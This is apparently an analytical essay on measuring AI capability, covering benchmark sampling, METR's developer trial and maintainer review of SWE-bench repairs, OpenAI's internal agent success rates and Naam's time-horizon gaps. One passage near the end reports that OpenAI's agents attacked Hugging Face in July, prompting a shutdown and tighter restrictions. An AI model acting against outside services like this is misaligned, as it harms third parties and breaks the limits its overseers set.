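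Every test is finite, but a finite test can still support a claim about a much larger set of tasks. If a tester draws 300 tasks at random from a long list and a model passes them all, she can be 95% confident that it would pass at least 99% of the list, however long the list is. A model that would pass less than 99% of the list would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 300. This method requires a list to draw from. GDPval had one for paid work, but nobody has a list of every cognitive task.

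Raji and colleagues have a stronger case when they object to how people choose the tasks. They argue that a test of general ability should take its tasks from a theory of that ability or from a systematic survey, but that the collections seem to contain whatever tasks their makers had available. Figures from Bean and colleagues suggest that choosing tasks this way was still common in 2024. Test batteries based on theories of human cognition partly address this objection, although those theories may not fit machines.

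The best reply to Raji and colleagues is that we also judge people to be generally capable without testing them on every possible task. If a new colleague fixes the printer, calms an angry customer, spots a mistake in the accounts and learns a new program in an afternoon, her co-workers conclude that she is generally capable, and they are usually right. Blaise Agüera y Arcas reasoned similarly when he said that AGI arrived with the first large language models.

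Probability theory supports this reply under certain conditions. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model has general ability and succeeds at 90% of new tasks, and another is that it has a set of separate skills that happens to cover half of them. Each success is 1.8 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so ten successes at unrelated tasks favour general ability by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357 to 1, even though not every task has been tested.

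Successes support general ability only on tasks the developer did not foresee. If the developer had trained the model on all ten kinds of task, the patchwork hypothesis would also predict success 90% of the time, and the ten results would favour neither hypothesis. Each failure is five times as likely under the patchwork hypothesis as under general ability, so eight successes and two failures favour general ability by only about 4 to 1. A few surprising failures at simple tasks can therefore outweigh many impressive successes.

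Variety also matters because the same results can fit more than one hypothesis, a point Reynolds takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well with the odd hypothesis that emeralds are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Finding more green emeralds before that date won't show which hypothesis is right. Similarly, success in law, mathematics, programming and spatial puzzles fits general ability, but it may also fit a narrower ability to do short tasks that come with all the necessary information. If every test consists of such tasks, adding another subject doesn't help to decide between the two.

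Long experience shows that people who can solve written problems in ten subjects can also remember what happened yesterday and ask for missing information, so narrow explanations of a person's high score are hardly worth considering. For models, they are often plausible. GPT-6 Astra's strongest results include mathematics problems with checkable answers and games with fixed rules. These results could come from a broad ability or from one concentrated on tasks that a program can score, which are the easiest to train on.

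Raji and colleagues are right that a high score on a benchmark, or even on a large collection of them, doesn't establish general ability. But the reply is right that general ability could still be proven. Separate successes can support the same conclusion without forming a chain. Reynolds accepts this if the successes are independent, but successes on three tests built from the same source material are not.

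The most informative next test is therefore one for which the general and narrow hypotheses predict different results. For Astra, that could be a task with no fixed goal, in which important information is missing and success depends on something the model learned the week before. Success at several unrelated tasks of that kind would support a claim of general ability far more than solving another hundred mathematics problems.

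## Comparing test scores with results in real work

If a programming test measures useful ability, models that do well on it should help programmers finish their work sooner. METR tested this with a randomised trial in early 2025, when the leading models could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The developers in the trial took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

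### The developer trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took an average of two hours each. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, though they could choose not to use AI.

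The trial measured

*S* = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time without AI) − 1,

so a negative value means that AI saves time. Here are the predictions and the result for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
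| Measured result | 119 |

The developers reported how long they worked on each task. After months of this, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, although their own records implied that it had slowed them down.

Earlier studies had found large benefits. In one experiment, AI made developers 56% faster, but the task was to write a basic web server, which is self-contained and resembles a lot of code in the models' training data. Studies of ordinary work found 14% to 51% more output, measured by lines of code or the number of changes that developers saved or submitted. AI can raise all of these measures even when developers get no more done, because it may write longer code or split one change into three. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having the developers define each task before the coin flip.

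The 19% slowdown depends on the developers as well as the AI. A developer who used AI only when it saved time could not have been slower on average, so part of the slowdown comes from developers who misjudged when to use it. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five contributed. They warn that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other settings, or that later models won't speed up the same developers.

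The trial is therefore poor evidence about the models of late 2026, but still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much time AI saves them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that in an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. They may well be right, but the developers in METR's trial were also confident that AI was saving them time.

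Preferences this strong also make such a trial harder to repeat. Developers who depend on AI may refuse to take part, or leave out the tasks they would hate to do without it. If AI saves the most time on those tasks, a new trial would underestimate AI's benefit.

### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench's automatic tests check whether a repair works. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, also care whether other people can read and extend it. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 repairs by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each repair. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

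For this adjustment, METR included 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the models' SWE-bench scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

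Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good work by a model as often as they reject good work by a person. But they may have recognised some of the human repairs, which were already part of their projects, and that would make the adjusted gap too large.

Some rejected repairs had only stylistic faults or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the bug or broke something else in the program. METR got a similar result when it counted every repair that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable, so fussiness about style doesn't explain the gap. About 85% of the human repairs met this lower standard.

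METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. The models' adjusted scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores, which would mean that SWE-bench scores increasingly overstated progress. But when METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the evidence for a growing gap is weak.

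METR's study shows that a SWE-bench score of 60% should not be read as meaning that a model resolves 60% of real issues. METR does not conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the work. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

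### OpenAI's record of its own research

OpenAI can observe its agents on work that its researchers want done. In November 2026 it published estimates of how often they finished research tasks without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied far more than this between different kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the period for such estimates as 1 August to 18 October. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, includes two kinds of task that other accounts leave out.

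| Task | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports completion rates by broad category of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single average hides these differences, even within one company's research department.

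A program can't check most of this work, so OpenAI has to estimate success. According to its September report, which covered January to July, an AI agent classified the outcome of each task when it could find out what had happened. OpenAI measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the published success rate can differ substantially from the true one. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were unclear, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The November report used an updated method, so its figures don't continue the September series.

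OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Such a change could raise the overall success rate even if the agents never improved. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference tasks, and do no other work, their overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% when monitoring grows from 20% of their tasks to 50%.

There are signs of such a shift. By August, the agents' output had increased in every category of research since January, and OpenAI singled out technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of task with the highest success rates. But for the shift to explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, given the two rates above, 43% of all the agents' work would have to move from inference code to monitoring.

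The bias can also go the other way. Researchers who trust their agents more may give them vaguer or harder tasks that would take a person just as long. OpenAI's September report says that researchers had begun delegating more high-level work. The best remedy would be to compare results on each kind of task over time, then combine them with fixed weights, as statisticians do with prices when they measure inflation. The agents probably improved, but how much is still uncertain.

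OpenAI's figures also lack a human baseline. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs. An experienced researcher given the same requests as OpenAI's agents, with no chance to ask questions, would presumably fail at some of them too. A success rate of 46% should be compared with that researcher's rate rather than 100%, but nobody has measured how often such a researcher succeeds.

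### The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Google DeepMind published a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period, so it shows no trend. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the two companies' charts to argue that time horizons based on benchmarks are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Based on benchmarks, he would expect horizons of roughly 9 hours and 6 hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

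Naam estimated those longer horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that five extra points on the index double the 80% horizon. METR did not measure these horizons on its tasks. The rule is based on models that METR had already tested, and newer models may not follow it.

However, the extrapolation accounts for only part of the gap. On METR's own chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. That is still 15 times OpenAI's figure and 27 times Google's, even though Mythos Preview is an older model.

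A better objection is that the two sides measure human time differently. The companies' estimates may assume a specialist who already knows the code and might be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times. If so, a job that counts as ten hours on METR's scale could count as one hour on the companies' scale. A tenfold correction would shrink the gaps to factors of about 3 and 4. Naam is right that a tenfold difference can't fully explain the gaps, but it could explain most of them.

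The 80% standard also makes the companies' figures very sensitive to tasks that no agent could have completed, such as those with an ambiguous request or a broken tool. The size of this effect depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, which can be estimated from OpenAI's October rates of 46% and 35%. If the two groups of tasks are placed at their midpoints on a doubling scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a curve of the kind METR uses has a slope of 0.46 per doubling of task length.

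Suppose 10% of tasks are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent then needs to succeed at 89% of the possible ones (0.8 ÷ 0.9). With that slope, the 80% horizon would fall by almost two-thirds, and the 50% horizon by less than a third. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no task would be short enough for an 80% success rate.

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such tasks, but he describes no such adjustment to Google's. If a tenth of Google's tasks were impossible and its experts were ten times as fast as METR's, the gap would shrink from 41-fold to about 1.4-fold. Both assumptions favor the benchmarks, so the true gap is probably larger. But without better information about the companies' tasks, it could be anything from slight to very large.

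Naam's second claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. The published rates for March and October allow a rough check at two levels of reliability:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

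The calculation supports Naam at 80% success, but at 50%, progress on OpenAI's real tasks was only somewhat slower than the doubling every 3.6 months in METR's November update. Agents may have become much better at difficult tasks without becoming much more dependable on easy ones. That would fit Gary Marcus's view that unreliability is the central problem.

However, the 80% row extends the curve to tasks far shorter than the two-hour ones it is based on. If OpenAI's March rate for the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for that month would have been under 6 minutes, and it would have nearly tripled by October. Naam's estimates deserve more weight than this one because he had the companies' charts to work from, but data classified by an AI agent could be off by a few points.

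Naam also compares the companies' figures with the original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, and finds that it overestimates task lengths more than 100-fold. The forecast used METR's scale, and its authors had warned that real work might differ greatly from benchmarks. Many readers would have understood the forecast to mean that AI could already take over months of ordinary work, and the comparison is a strong reason not to plan on that basis.

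### Limits of the AI and limits of the organisation

A model can be very good at a task and still make little difference to what an organisation produces. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%.

One explanation is that coding is only part of the work of releasing software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code and test the product with users. If coding is a fraction *c* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, then

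overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *c* + *c*/*k*).

An increase of 180% means *k* is 2.8. If coding took 36% of the time, releases would come 1.3 times as often, which matches the observed increase. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. If this explanation is right, the organisation would gain more by speeding up its reviews than by buying a better model.

The other explanation is that much of the additional code wasn't worth releasing. As Becker and colleagues point out, AI can produce more code without getting more work done. In that case the limit is the quality of the AI's work, and faster reviews would help very little. The two percentages can't show which explanation is right, but data on how long finished code waits for a reviewer and how often reviewers send it back would help.

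Checking takes time too, as it did on GDPval. Suppose a researcher reviews an agent's attempt at a three-hour task and redoes the work herself if it's no good. With a success rate of 46%, the agent saves her an average of about 83 minutes of work, so she saves time overall only if the review takes less than that. For monitoring a training run, where the success rate is 79%, the limit would be over two hours. The same model can therefore save time in one job and waste it in another, depending on how hard it is to spot a mistake. TechRadar reports that work which looks finished can contain errors that need substantial correction.

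OpenAI's research also depends on computing power, and OpenAI warns in its September report that the tasks AI does worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Security rules can also limit what agents accomplish. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI shut down the service it used to train agents, then restored it with far more restrictions. An agent without permission to start a job can't launch a training run, however capable it is, so a success rate of 35% may partly reflect security policy.

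Other limits seem to come from the agents themselves. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce low-quality work that needs close review. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in later training and safety still attributed every idea they named to people.

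Success rates on delegated tasks don't measure this contribution, because a person has already decided that each task is worth doing. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output in September. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that reflects what the agents can do or what researchers allow them to do. One of the pretraining researchers thought he was still a better judge of ideas than the agents, but he had no confidence that this would last.

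### What tests can miss

Public tests can also understate how useful a model is. A model taking SWE-bench has no reviewer to talk to, and OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents finished without intervention. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention. If that proportion still held in October, which it may not, an unaided success rate of 35% would mean that agents succeeded more than 70% of the time when help was allowed. The higher figure may matter more to a company that already employs researchers to provide that help.

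OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", able to carry out some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is consistent with the data because OpenAI's definition specifies well-defined tasks under human direction. A system can meet that definition and still fail most of the time at a six-hour task when nobody helps.

Tests usually measure one agent at a time, but by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at once during their busiest periods. A failed attempt wastes little of a researcher's time if the agent was working in the background and the failure is obvious. Some benefits don't appear as completed tasks. For example, OpenAI's researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments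 noticed falling attendance, and one stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

Automatic grading can also reject good work. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 AI repairs, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench's tests, and found acceptable repairs for only one issue. OpenAI's audit found that many of the problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions. Both findings can be true, because an unfair test lowers a model's score only when the model's repair is otherwise good, and 27 issues are too few to rule out a substantial error rate. The maintainers' review is therefore much stronger evidence that SWE-bench overstated what these models could do in one attempt than it is of how often the tests wrongly rejected their repairs.
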